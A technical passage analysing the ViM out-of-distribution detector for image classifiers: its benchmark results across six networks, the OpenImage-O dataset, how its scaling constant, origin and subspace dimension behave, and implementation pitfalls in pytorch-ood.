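The residual's AUROC rises in the same order as its average length, though this is only four data points. Wang and colleagues don't report the average length for ID images, so it is hard to judge how unusual a length of 4.65 is. The AUROC gives some idea, since a plant image had a longer residual than a random ID image about three-quarters of the time. The residual was therefore still useful on iNaturalist, and adding it to log-sum-exp raised the AUROC by 4.8 points.

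The log-sum-exp part of ViM also contributed to the weak result. On these plants, log-sum-exp alone scored 3.5 points below the maximum softmax probability and 8.5 points below KL matching. Adding the residual did not make up the whole difference.

This weakness did not appear on every network. On iNaturalist, ViM had the highest AUROC for three of the paper's six networks, the second highest for ViT-B/16, and the third highest for BiT and ResNet-50d. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on a newer transformer, EVA02-L, and ViM performed best on the same plants, with an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 1.2%.

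### ViT and four other networks

On ViT-B/16, ViM's average AUROC was 96.23%, just ahead of the Mahalanobis distance at 96.02%. ViM was ahead on Textures and, by much less, on OpenImage-O, while the Mahalanobis distance was ahead on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Without Textures, the Mahalanobis distance would have had the higher average.

Log-sum-exp was also better than the residual on ViT-B/16, the reverse of the result on BiT. Pretraining probably explains much of this. ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-O comes from, so the outliers in ImageNet-O were not really new to it. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples* and warned that the dataset becomes trivial for networks trained on that collection. Log-sum-exp reached an AUROC of 90.46% on ImageNet-O with ViT-B/16, but only 60.60% with DeiT, a similar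 transformer trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

Results were generally better with ViT than with BiT, except on Textures, where ViM's AUROC was 95.34% with ViT and 98.92% with BiT. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because ViT responds strongly to local patches, and a picture of a texture can share these with a picture of a whole object. They did not test this explanation.

The next table gives average AUROCs (in percent) over the same four outlier sets for all six networks. RepVGG and ResNet-50d are convolutional networks, like BiT. Swin, like ViT-B/16, was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

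| Network | Log-sum-exp | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM | ViM's gain over its better part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 | 6.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.02 | 96.23 | 1.33 |
| RepVGG | 76.36 | 84.19 | 86.07 | 87.81 | 3.62 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.08 | 87.01 | 88.33 | 89.22 | 2.21 |
| Swin | 87.77 | 92.88 | 92.16 | 94.11 | 1.23 |
| DeiT | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.03 | 85.25 | 1.10 |

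ViM had the highest average on every network, but the gain from combining feature residuals with logits was by far the largest on BiT, the network behind the paper's headline result. On three of the other five networks, the gain was less than 1.4 points.

On DeiT, nearly all of ViM's improvement over log-sum-exp came from the residual. The residual alone had an average 11.35 points higher than that of log-sum-exp, and adding the logits raised the difference to 12.45 points. ViM did less well on FPR95 with this network, accepting 69.95% of outliers on average. Five of the eight other scores accepted fewer, including the maximum softmax probability at 66.43%.

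The detailed results for DeiT also contain a misprint. Wang and colleagues list ViM's AUROC on ImageNet-O as 95.30%, but their reported average of 85.25% is only possible if the figure is 75.30%. The Mahalanobis distance was therefore slightly better on that set, at 75.95%.

With this correction, ViM had a higher AUROC than both of its parts in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and outlier set. The exception was ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O, where the residual alone scored 0.13 points higher. The gains are often small, but their consistency is good evidence that the two scores contain different information, at least on these four outlier sets.

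### Why Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O

The choice of outliers can decide which kind of score appears better. On BiT, the Textures images have long residuals, which favour feature scores, while the iNaturalist subset, which contains only plants, favours logit scores. The residual would therefore look much better than log-sum-exp in a test on Textures alone, and much worse in a test on iNaturalist alone.

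ImageNet-O disadvantages confidence scores by design. Hendrycks and colleagues kept images from outside the 1,000 classes only if a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and then selected the visually clear ones by hand. They measured confidence by the maximum softmax probability, so it's unsurprising that this score reached an AUROC of only 57.12% on BiT, which is also from the ResNet family. On average over all four sets, the residual is 5.7 points ahead of log-sum-exp on BiT, but without ImageNet-O its lead shrinks to 1.6 points.

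Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O to reduce this kind of bias. They started from the 125,436 test photographs in OpenImages, a collection without a fixed list of topics. A classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes for each photograph. A human labeller saw the photograph next to the most similar training image from each of those classes, decided whether it belonged to any of the ten, and could mark it as difficult. At least two people labelled each photograph independently, and the team kept only those that both considered OOD. They also inspected a random sample at the end. About 14% of the photographs remained.

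Checking individual images avoids the overlaps that come from choosing whole categories by name. But it can miss an ID object if the classifier doesn't rank the object's class among the top ten, which may explain some of the ID images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in the set.

Wang and colleagues also wanted a set that researchers could not easily "hack" with a method suited to one topic. To measure this, they subtracted the average AUROC of the nine scores on BiT from the highest for each set. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist, 10.52 on Textures and 14.39 on ImageNet-O. They interpret a larger gap to mean that a set is easier to improve on. However, the gap doesn't measure how narrow a set is, since iNaturalist contains only plants and its gap is almost as small as OpenImage-O's. A large gap could also mean that a set separates strong detectors from weak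 ones well.

Matching each outlier to the ImageNet class it most resembles according to BiT gives better evidence of variety. The matches for OpenImage-O are spread over more classes than those for the other three sets. ViM had the highest AUROC on OpenImage-O for all six networks, leading the next-best score by between 0.1 points (DeiT) and 2.6 points (BiT). This result is more convincing than the lead on Textures, although the researchers who proposed ViM also built OpenImage-O. Rozumnyi and colleagues later found that the best score on OpenImage-O with EVA02-L was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales features to length one.

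## What the scaling constant equalises

ViM needs a constant because residual lengths and logits have unrelated units. Suppose someone multiplies every feature by 10 and divides the last layer's weights by 10. The classifier computes the same logits, but every residual is ten times as long and would dominate an unscaled sum. The matching constant α becomes ten times smaller because the mean residual length is ten times larger, so the virtual logit stays the same.

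Many other constants would pass this test, such as a ratio of medians or standard deviations. Wang and colleagues chose the ratio of means because they wanted the residual and the logits to be equally important. Matching the means doesn't guarantee equal importance, because the ranking of inputs depends on how much each term varies.

### Means and spreads

Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the virtual logit were 10 for every input, ViM would rank inputs exactly as log-sum-exp does.

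Suppose a network's largest logit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 over the training images, and the residual length has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then α is 10 / 5 = 2, so the virtual logit also has a mean of 10, but its standard deviation is only 1. If the two terms are uncorrelated, the residual accounts for about a tenth of the variance of ViM's score.

The usual alternative is to standardise each score, which means subtracting its mean over ID data and dividing by its standard deviation. Write r for the residual length, s for the log-sum-exp score, and σ for a standard deviation. The standardised outlier score is

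(r − mean r) / σᵣ − (s − mean s) / σₛ

Multiplying this by σₛ and dropping the constants doesn't change the ranking, and leaves

(σₛ / σᵣ) r − s

This is ViM's sum form with σₛ / σᵣ in place of α. Log-sum-exp usually varies about as much as the largest logit, so the new weight in the example is 3 / 0.5 = 6, three times α. In general,

α ÷ (σₛ / σᵣ) = (σᵣ / mean r) ÷ (σₛ / mean largest logit)

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Compared with standardising, ViM multiplies the residual's weight by roughly the ratio of the residual's coefficient of variation to that of the logits, which here is 0.1 / 0.3, or about a third. The less the residual varies relative to its mean on familiar images, the less it affects ViM's ranking.

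The two weights can rank the same two inputs differently. Input A has a residual of 6.5 and an ordinary log-sum-exp of 10. Input B has an ordinary residual of 5 and a log-sum-exp of 6. With ViM's weight of 2, A scores 13 − 10 = 3 and B scores 10 − 6 = 4, so B looks more unusual. With a weight of 6, A scores 29 and B scores 24. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about one ID image in 740 has a residual as long as A's and one in 11 has a log-sum-exp as low as B's, so ViM gives the rarer input the lower score.

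Standardising is common in later hybrids. *TriScore* (2026) calls it the standard way to combine scores after training. Yang and colleagues use it in CORE because log-sum-exp typically ranges from 5 to 30, while their other signal, a cosine, lies between −1 and 1.

Matching the mean and spread of two scores can still leave their distributions with different shapes, as *Combine and Conquer* (2024) points out. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) instead converts each score to a p-value, the share of ID inputs that look at least as unusual, and then to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Both scores then have the same distribution on ID data. If the p-values come from counting ID examples, however, they can't separate inputs beyond the most extreme example. A residual twice as long as any in the ID sample would get the same value as one ten times as long, whereas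 ViM keeps the difference.

### An argument for matching means

One advantage of mean matching over standardising is that the changes in ViM's two terms roughly cancel when a typical feature is scaled towards or away from the origin. With the weight of 6 that standardising gives in the example network, doubling a typical feature adds 30 to the residual term but only 10 to the logit term, so a longer feature gets a higher outlier score and a shorter one gets a lower score.

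A detector that counts short features as evidence that an input is in-distribution (ID) could often do worse, because outliers may have shorter features. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, assumed that outliers have smaller features and tested the sum of a feature's absolute values as a detector. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, this sum separated outliers from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 78.22%. ViM doesn't count short features as evidence of ID data, but it also gets no benefit from feature length.

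### The best weight depends on the outliers

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) add two scores from a diffusion model and show that the best linear weights are C⁻¹Δ. Here C is the covariance matrix of the two scores, and Δ is the difference between the outliers' mean scores and the ID means, so computing it requires outliers.

Applied to an uncorrelated residual and log-sum-exp, the formula gives the residual a best weight of

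(σₛ / σᵣ) × (dᵣ / dₛ)

Here dᵣ is how far the outliers raise the average residual, and dₛ is how far they lower the average log-sum-exp, each in standard deviations. Standardising is right if the outliers shift both equally. In the example, α = 2 is right if they shift log-sum-exp three times as far as the residual. Each rule therefore amounts to a guess about the outliers, even though neither uses outlier data.

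Javid and colleagues choose their weights from ID data alone. They measure the model's sensitivity to small changes at several noise levels, standardise each measurement, and give more weight to those with a smaller coefficient of variation, because they treat steadiness on ID data as a sign of reliability. This weighting is nearly the reverse of ViM's, which reduces the influence of a steady residual.

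### Changes that leave the classifier the same

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all the biases changes α without changing any probability. The table shows several such changes to the example network. All five versions give every input the same class probabilities.

| Change | Mean largest logit | Mean residual | α | Weight from standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
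| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Features × 10, weights ÷ 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Add 10 to every bias | 20 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Subtract 10 from every bias | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Subtract 12 from every bias | −2 | 5 | −0.4 | 6 |

For simplicity, the residuals in the table stay fixed when the biases change. In practice, changing the biases also moves ViM's origin, which can change the residuals.

In the fourth row, ViM reduces to log-sum-exp. In the last row, a longer residual makes an input look more familiar, which is the opposite of its intended effect. The pytorch-ood code divides the mean maximum logit by the mean residual norm and writes the result to a log, but doesn't check its sign.

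A large offset is unlikely in a network trained with softmax cross-entropy. The derivatives of this loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the biases. Weight decay, if it applies to them, only pulls them towards zero. The risk is greater for classifiers trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. A logit of zero then means a probability of 50%, so a network that gives its top class about 50% on average would have an α near zero.

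Passing log-probabilities to ViM instead of logits would be worse, because ViM would then rank inputs in the reverse order of their residuals. The log-sum-exp of log-probabilities is zero for every input, so only the residual term would affect the ranking. The largest log-probability is never positive, so α, which multiplies the residual, would be negative. pytorch-ood avoids this by computing the logits itself from the features, weights and biases.

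### Smaller logits

Training methods can also shrink the largest logits. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) reports that both markedly lower the largest logits, more so for ID images than for outliers. The logits therefore separate the two groups less well.

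This would be a reason to rely more on the residual, but α decreases. If the mean largest logit falls from 10 to 5 and the residuals stay the same, α falls from 2 to 1. The residual's relative influence may fall by less than half, or may rise, because the spread of log-sum-exp probably shrinks too.

Dividing every logit by the same number shrinks α in proportion, but log-sum-exp does not shrink in proportion. For example, a network with 1,000 classes might give one image a largest logit of 10 and another a largest logit of 7, with every other logit at zero.

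| | All logits as they are | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp, first image | 10.04 | 7.05 |
| Log-sum-exp, second image | 7.65 | 6.94 |
| Difference | 2.40 | 0.11 |
| α | 2 | 1 |
| Difference in residual length that offsets it | 1.20 | 0.11 |

Before the change, the second image needs a residual 1.2 shorter to look as familiar as the first. After the change, a residual 0.11 shorter is enough, so the residual counts about eleven times as much relative to the logits. When the logits are small, the 999 other classes dominate the sum of exponentials, and the largest logit barely affects it. Standardising would offset most of this change, because the spread of log-sum-exp would shrink along with the differences between images.

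People often divide logits by a constant, called a temperature, to correct an overconfident classifier. The predicted classes stay the same, but a ViM detector fitted to the rescaled logits can rank inputs quite differently from one fitted to the original logits.

### Training images as the yardstick

ViM computes both means on training images, which may not represent new ID images well. The principal subspace fits the training features as closely as D directions can, so training images tend to have shorter residuals than new images. An overfitted network widens this gap and also produces larger logits on the images it has memorised. Shorter residuals and larger logits both raise α. If the mean largest logit is 10 on both sets of images, but the mean residual length is 4 on training images and 5 on new ones, α is 2.5 instead of 2.

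The calculation fails with very few images, because a subspace of 1,000 directions can contain any 1,000 features exactly, which leaves no residual to divide by. The number of images matters much less once there are plenty. When Yang and colleagues fitted ViM on all the ImageNet-1K training images instead of about 1% of them (roughly 13 per class), the average AUROC over eight outlier sets rose from 82.4% to 83.0% on ResNet-50, from 77.4% to 78.1% on ViT-B/16, and from 89.6% to 90.4% on Swin-B.

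That comparison doesn't measure the effect of the network's overfitting, because both samples come from its training set. Computing α on held-out ID images would remove that effect. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compute their own standardising constants this way, using only validation images that the network classifies correctly.

### Multiplying α by a factor

Wang and colleagues tested their choice of α on BiT and ViT-B/16 by multiplying it by different factors. A larger factor gives the residual more weight relative to the logits. A factor of 1, which leaves α unchanged, worked best overall. They also argue that the two sources should count equally because nobody knows the outliers in advance. They write that a different constant can easily suit some kinds of outliers but rarely improves the results on every set at once.

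The test is better evidence for α than the argument is. "Equally important" could mean equal means, equal spreads or equal ability to separate outliers, and the argument gives no reason to prefer equal means. Standardising corresponds to one of the possible factors in the test, which would be 3 in the example network. If the factor for BiT or ViT-B/16 fell within the range that Wang and colleagues tried, their result is evidence against standardising on that network, unless the factor was close to 1. They don't report the spreads, so the factors are unknown.

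The result also depends on the choice of outlier sets. The residual does very well on Textures with BiT, so giving Textures more or less weight in the four-set average would probably change the best factor. Wang and colleagues ran the test on only two of their six networks.

Xia and Bouganis give an example of how much the outliers matter. They describe ViM as a sum with a constant that the user can set, and tested it on images very unlike ordinary photographs. The table shows FPR95 for the ResNet-50 trained on 200 classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images.

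| Outliers | Log-sum-exp | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise images | 29.05 | 20.92 | 0.31 |
| Frames from colonoscopy videos | 14.19 | 99.64 | 44.55 |

On the noise images, ViM almost eliminates the errors that the residual and the logits each make alone. On the colonoscopy frames, the residual is worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 38.09%, so these frames usually have shorter residuals than familiar photographs. Any positive weight on the residual is therefore likely to worsen detection on them. A user who tuned the constant on these frames would probably set it to zero and lose most of the benefit on noise, while tuning on noise would give no reason to reduce it.

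Xia and Bouganis raise a further objection to any fixed weight. A user may also want to reject ID images that the network misclassifies, and the residual is no better than chance at separating these from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 47.59%. The maximum softmax probability reaches 90.41% on this task and ViM 80.62%. Increasing the residual's weight to detect more outliers therefore makes misclassified ID images harder to detect.

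### Tuning the constant on outliers

An alternative to a fixed rule is to collect some outliers and pick the constant that gives the best detection on them. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test outliers, which inflates the results. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore set aside validation outliers for tuning and require that they share no classes with the test outliers. For CIFAR they use 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and for ImageNet they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

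Separate classes prevent direct leakage, but tuning still depends on the validation outliers resembling those in later data. This condition is easier to meet on the ImageNet benchmark than in real use, because the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the benchmark's test sets.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had already objected that the outliers used for tuning may differ from those in the application. They proposed a test that uses one dataset for the ID data, a second for the tuning outliers, and a third for the test outliers. With this kind of test, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) showed that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector varied a lot with the tuning set. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, tuning on handwritten digits or on letters worked best for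 detecting pictures of clothing, but a different set worked best for detecting Tiny ImageNet photographs.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found the same problem in newer detectors. Changing the tuning set could even change which detector ranked first. They didn't tune ViM, but they found that a poor tuning set can hurt the nearest-neighbour score, which also has only one parameter. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.79% after tuning on noise images and 86.37% after tuning on slightly altered ID images.

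Mondal and colleagues' own method removes some classes from the training data, retrains the network without them, and tunes the detector to recognise the missing classes as outliers. This gave the most consistent improvement for detectors with three or seven parameters, and mixed results for those with one. To apply it to ViM, a user would have to tune and transfer a multiplier for α rather than α itself, which depends on the units of each retrained network. The procedure also requires a lot of extra training, whereas ViM's appeal is that it needs none. On ImageNet-1K, they tried six numbers of missing classes with five random selections each, which required 30 extra networks.

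Tuning on removed classes avoids external outliers but still relies on an assumption about which outliers matter. Removed classes come from the same collection as the ID data, so they are likely to resemble near-OOD inputs. For the seven-parameter detector, tuning on them instead of OpenImage-O raised the near-OOD AUROC from 76.82% to 78.08% but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 95.27% to 91.90%.

Shin and Kim add a second score to an existing detector, which measures how unusual a feature is within a 16-dimensional subspace for its predicted class. They standardise both scores and fix the new one's weight in advance at 0.5, because they trust the established detector more, but they don't claim that 0.5 is the best weight. Adding the new score to ViM, with ViM's own α unchanged, raised near-OOD AUROC by 2.9 points on ViT-B/16, 5.3 on ResNet-50 and 3.6 on Swin-T, and far-OOD AUROC by between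 0.2 and 2.2 points.

Shin and Kim then varied the weight across networks. The near-OOD gains levelled off at a weight of about 0.5 on some networks but kept growing on others. A weight of 0.25 kept most of the near-OOD gain and hurt performance on far-OOD images less, so they suggest that users with their own priorities or validation data may prefer a different value.

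## Where to put the origin and how many directions to keep

ViM's residual depends on the origin from which it measures features and on D, the number of directions it keeps in the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues present their origin as a way to simplify the algebra, and they choose D by rules of thumb. The origin makes little difference when D is large, but a badly chosen D can leave no residual.

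### What ViM's origin removes

ViM's origin o removes the bias exactly only if Wᵀo = −b has a solution. For ViT-B/16, this system has 1,000 equations and 768 unknowns, so it has no solution unless b happens to lie in the column space of Wᵀ.

Suppose three classes share a single feature dimension, with weights 1, 0 and −1 and biases 0, 1 and 0. The middle class has a logit of 1 for every feature value, so no choice of origin can make all three logits zero. The pseudoinverse instead gives the point that minimizes the sum of squared logits, which is o = 0. With the dimensions of ViT-B/16, a bias vector pointing in a random direction would keep about 23% of its squared length on average after the origin is shifted, because the 768 feature dimensions leave at least 232 of the 1,000 logit dimensions outside the span of the weights.

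Because of the leftover bias, scaling x − o no longer scales the logits and the residual by exactly the same factor, but ViM's logits are still correct.

Even when a solution exists, it can lie far from zero. Softmax cross-entropy doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors or the sum of the biases, so weight decay shrinks the sum of the weight vectors towards zero. It then takes a very long step in feature space to raise all the logits together or to cancel a bias that all the classes share.

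For example, take two classes with weight vectors (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), each with a bias of 0.1. The shared bias has no effect on any probability, but it moves the origin from (0, 0) to (0, −10). If the second component of both weight vectors were zero instead of 0.01, the pseudoinverse would leave the origin at (0, 0).

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) studied the direction of this shift, p = (Wᵀ)⁺1, where 1 is a vector of C ones. If Wᵀp = 1, adding p to a feature raises every logit by one and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant c to every bias moves ViM's origin by −cp.

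On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, p almost coincided with the feature direction with the weakest non-zero effect on the logits, as in the example. It also overlapped strongly with the directions in which the training features vary most, especially the first. ViM keeps those directions in P, so moving the origin along p should have little effect on the residual. Zöngür and colleagues leave the bias out of their own formulas, partly because including it made no practical difference.

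### Centring on the training mean

Textbook PCA uses the training mean μ as its origin. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason: the subspace should describe how features vary around the centre of their distribution. ViM's subspace also depends on where that centre lies relative to o.

Let S be the covariance matrix of n training features, and let m = μ − o be the offset of the mean. Each shifted feature is x − o = (x − μ) + m. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

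XᵀX / n = S + mmᵀ

The second term adds ‖m‖² to the average squared length along m. If ‖m‖² is much larger than the largest variance, the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along m, so one of ViM's D directions represents the mean.

In a ResNet, the direction of the mean feature vector m is likely to hold much of the features' total squared length, because the features are averages of numbers that cannot be negative. Suppose the origin o is zero and each of the 2,048 feature values has a mean equal to its standard deviation. Then ‖m‖² equals the total variance, so the direction of m holds at least half of the total squared length.

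The choice of origin can reverse which outliers the residual detects. Suppose o is zero and the training features have a mean of (0, 0, 10), with uncorrelated coordinates whose standard deviations are 2, 1 and 0.5. With D = 2, ViM keeps the third coordinate because of its mean and the first because of its variance, whereas centred PCA keeps the first and second.

| Input | Residual from ViM's origin | Residual from the training mean |
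|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10), the mean itself | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4, 10) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 0 | 4 |

The second input is four standard deviations from the mean in the second coordinate, and only ViM's residual detects it. The third is eight standard deviations from the mean in the third coordinate, and only the centred residual detects it. ViM's full score might still flag the third input, because a feature closer to the origin has smaller logits.

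Centred PCA with D = 1 would keep only the first coordinate and detect both outliers. A fairer comparison therefore gives ViM one more direction than centred PCA. The remaining difference is that ViM ignores movement along the line from o through the mean.

### When the two origins agree

ViM's residual is the distance from x to the flat surface that passes through o and extends in the directions of P. The centred residual is the distance from x to the flat surface that passes through μ and extends in the directions of the centred principal subspace. For a given D, the two residuals are equal on every input exactly when the offset m lies in that subspace, assuming there is no tie for the last direction kept.

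If m lies inside that subspace, adding mmᵀ to the covariance increases the squared length only within the subspace, so the top D directions still span it. Moving the origin from μ to o then shifts the surface along itself, so no distance to it changes. Conversely, if the distances agree for every input, the two surfaces are identical, so each contains both μ and o.

In the three-dimensional example, m points along the third coordinate, which centred PCA discards. If the standard deviations were 0.5, 1 and 2, both methods would keep the second and third coordinates and give the same residual.

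In practice, m may lie only partly inside the centred subspace. ViM drops roughly one minor direction to represent the mean, which should rarely matter when D = 1,000 but is a tenth of its directions when D = 10. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, for instance, the ten class means differ from their average in at most nine directions, so centred PCA needs only nine, while ViM may need a tenth for the mean.

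Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include both kinds of residual in a benchmark of 22 scores. Their ViM and residual scores use ViM's origin. Their PCA reconstruction error uses the training mean and keeps enough directions to reach a chosen share of the variance. On fine-tuned vision transformers, ViM and the PCA error were among the leading scores for near-OOD images. ViM and the residual were among the leading scores for far-OOD images, and a nonlinear version of the PCA error did best for images in between. These results don't show which origin is better, because the rules for D also differ and ViM also uses logits.

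### Getting the origin right in code

pytorch-ood follows ViM in not subtracting the training mean, and Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the same procedure in their benchmark. The variable that pytorch-ood calls `principal_subspace` actually holds the residual directions, which could mislead someone who modifies the code.

Passing the shifted features to an ordinary PCA function gives different directions, because the function subtracts the mean, which cancels the shift. Using these directions to project x − o mixes two origins, the mean and o. In the three-dimensional example, the residual would be the third coordinate, which is about 10 for ordinary features. The outlier (0, 0, 6) would have a residual of only 6, so it would look more familiar than the training data.

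### The extremes of D

With D = 0, the residual is the whole shifted feature, x − o, so the residual score alone measures only its length. ViM still measures more than length because it also subtracts the log-sum-exp score.

When the origin removes the bias exactly, the largest logit is the feature's length ‖x − o‖ times a number c that depends only on the feature's direction. This number is large when the feature points in nearly the same direction as a class weight vector. The matching constant α is then an average of c over the training images, with longer features counting more. The difference between the virtual logit and the largest logit is

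α‖x − o‖ − max lᵢ = ‖x − o‖(α − c)

ViM with D = 0 therefore tends to flag features that align poorly with every class, and it needs no PCA. But small deviations in directions where the training features vary little have much less effect on the score. In the earlier two-class example, the training features had a third coordinate of ±0.5, and ViM with D = 2 gave (4, 0, 1.5) a score of 7.98. With D = 0, α falls from 8 to 0.99 and the score falls to 0.22. The training features score −0.02 in both cases.

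At the other extreme, D = N makes every residual zero, so computing α requires division by zero. Values of D just below N can also cause trouble, because the training features may have almost no length in the remaining directions. Suppose the mean largest logit is 10 and the mean residual length is only 0.001, so α is 10,000. A new ID image with a residual length of 0.002 then gets a virtual logit of 20, even though its residual is only 0.001 longer than average.

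Between the extremes, a larger D makes a deviation more visible if it lies in the directions that remain in the residual. To see how much, suppose the residual coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean largest logit is 10, and an outlier deviates by 10 in one of the remaining directions.

| Directions in the residual | Average ID length | Typical outlier length | Average ID virtual logit | Typical outlier virtual logit |
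|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 18.9 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 10 | 27.2 |

The same deviation raises the virtual logit by 0.5 in the first row and 17.2 in the last. The standard deviation of the virtual logit over ID images also grows, but only from about 0.2 to 1.8. However, with fewer residual directions, an outlier is less likely to deviate in one of them. If its deviation lies entirely inside P, the residual doesn't change.

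Real residual directions have unequal variances, and those with the largest variances contribute most to the length. Raising D removes these first.

### Rules for choosing D

Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to the number of classes, C, based on earlier work that represents each class by a single direction. This can't work for ViT-B/16, which has more classes than feature dimensions, so for such networks they recommend a value between N/3 and 2N/3. In their experiments, they use D = 1,000 when N is above 1,500 and D = 512 otherwise, which is 2N/3 for ViT-B/16.

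Another common rule keeps enough directions to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. Zöngür and colleagues report that 512 directions are enough for this on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions, about half the number that ViM's default would keep.

The ActSub detector splits the feature space using the weights instead of PCA. It orders the directions by how strongly they affect the logits, then puts the first k in one part and the rest in another. It sets k so that the two parts of a training feature have the same length on average. By Pythagoras, each part then holds about half of the squared length.

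The table applies these rules to a network with 2,048 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes, and to one with 512 dimensions and ten classes. It applies the equal-length rule to ViM's eigenvectors to allow a direct comparison.

| Rule | N = 2,048, C = 1,000 | N = 512, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| N/3 to 2N/3 | 683 to 1,365 | 171 to 341 |
| ViM's defaults | 1,000 | 512, which leaves no residual |
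| 95% of the variance | 512 (ResNet-50) | 261 |
| Equal average lengths | 1 | 6 |

The last two rules depend on the features. For the smaller network, the table is based on a mean at the origin, ten directions with 9% of the variance each, and an even split of the remaining 10% among the other 502. The first ten directions then account for 90%, and reaching 95% takes another 251. For the larger network, the equal-length result is based on the assumption that the direction of the mean accounts for half of the squared length, as in the earlier ResNet example.

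A result of D = 1 makes little sense for ViM, because the residual would contain almost all the differences between classes. ActSub avoids this problem because it orders directions by the weights, so the position of the mean doesn't affect the order. For the ten-class network, though, at most ten directions affect the logits. The remaining 502 or more are tied, so any k above ten divides them arbitrarily.

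Keeping a fixed share of the variance also differs from keeping the same share of the squared length. If the mean accounts for half of the squared length, keeping 95% of the squared length keeps only 90% of the variance. Applying the 95% rule to ViM's eigenvalues therefore keeps fewer directions than applying it to those of centred PCA.

The most serious problem is that the default of 512 leaves no residual for a ResNet-18, which has only 512 feature dimensions. Wang and colleagues didn't run into this because the smallest of their six networks has 768. pytorch-ood has no default for D and replaces the user's value with N/2 only if it is greater than N, the number of feature dimensions. For a ResNet-18, entering 1,000 therefore produces a warning and a working detector with D = 256, but entering 512 makes α infinite and every score undefined.

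A value of D between N/3 and 2N/3 can fail too, because features may fill far fewer than N dimensions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that the training features in one 512-dimensional layer spanned at most 85 dimensions. For such features, even D = 171, about N/3, would leave only directions in which the training data have almost no length, so α would be enormous. Plotting the eigenvalues before choosing D would reveal this.

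### How much the choice matters

Wang and colleagues varied D on BiT and ViT-B/16 and found only small changes in performance over a wide range. One likely reason is that α rises as the residual gets shorter, so the mean virtual logit stays the same. Both networks were trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the test gives little evidence about small networks or datasets with few classes.

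Other detectors have proved more sensitive to the number of directions, but the tests that showed this did not vary D in ViM itself. Zöngür and colleagues changed the ratio between the lengths of ActSub's two parts on a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet. Making either part longer than the other lowered the average AUROC. A smaller k put directions that matter for classification into the wrong part, and a larger k caused the opposite error.

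Shen and colleagues found that a relatively low dimension worked best on CIFAR-10. Their method trains one subspace on ID features and another on example outliers, then compares the residuals from the two. Judging by their parameter counts, they still kept about half of the 128 feature dimensions on CIFAR-10, and 512 of 2,048 on ImageNet. The method adapts the network to the subspaces during training, so the best dimension may not carry over to ViM, which leaves the network unchanged.

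*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) reports the opposite trend for a detector based on a diffusion model, which performed worse when it kept a smaller share of the variance. That detector uses the part of the representation inside the subspace and discards the residual, so its result suggests that the main directions contain useful evidence. It does not suggest that ViM should remove more of them from its residual.

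Li and colleagues found that the best components for one outlier set can hurt detection on others, which is a stronger reason to doubt that one D suits every kind of outlier.

Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting D on held-out outliers when they are available. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead tune the PCA dimension on ID images alone, choosing the value whose score best separates correct predictions from mistakes. This avoids guessing what the outliers look like, but it may work poorly for the residual, which was no better than chance at detecting misclassified images in Xia and Bouganis's test.

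### Where outliers leave traces

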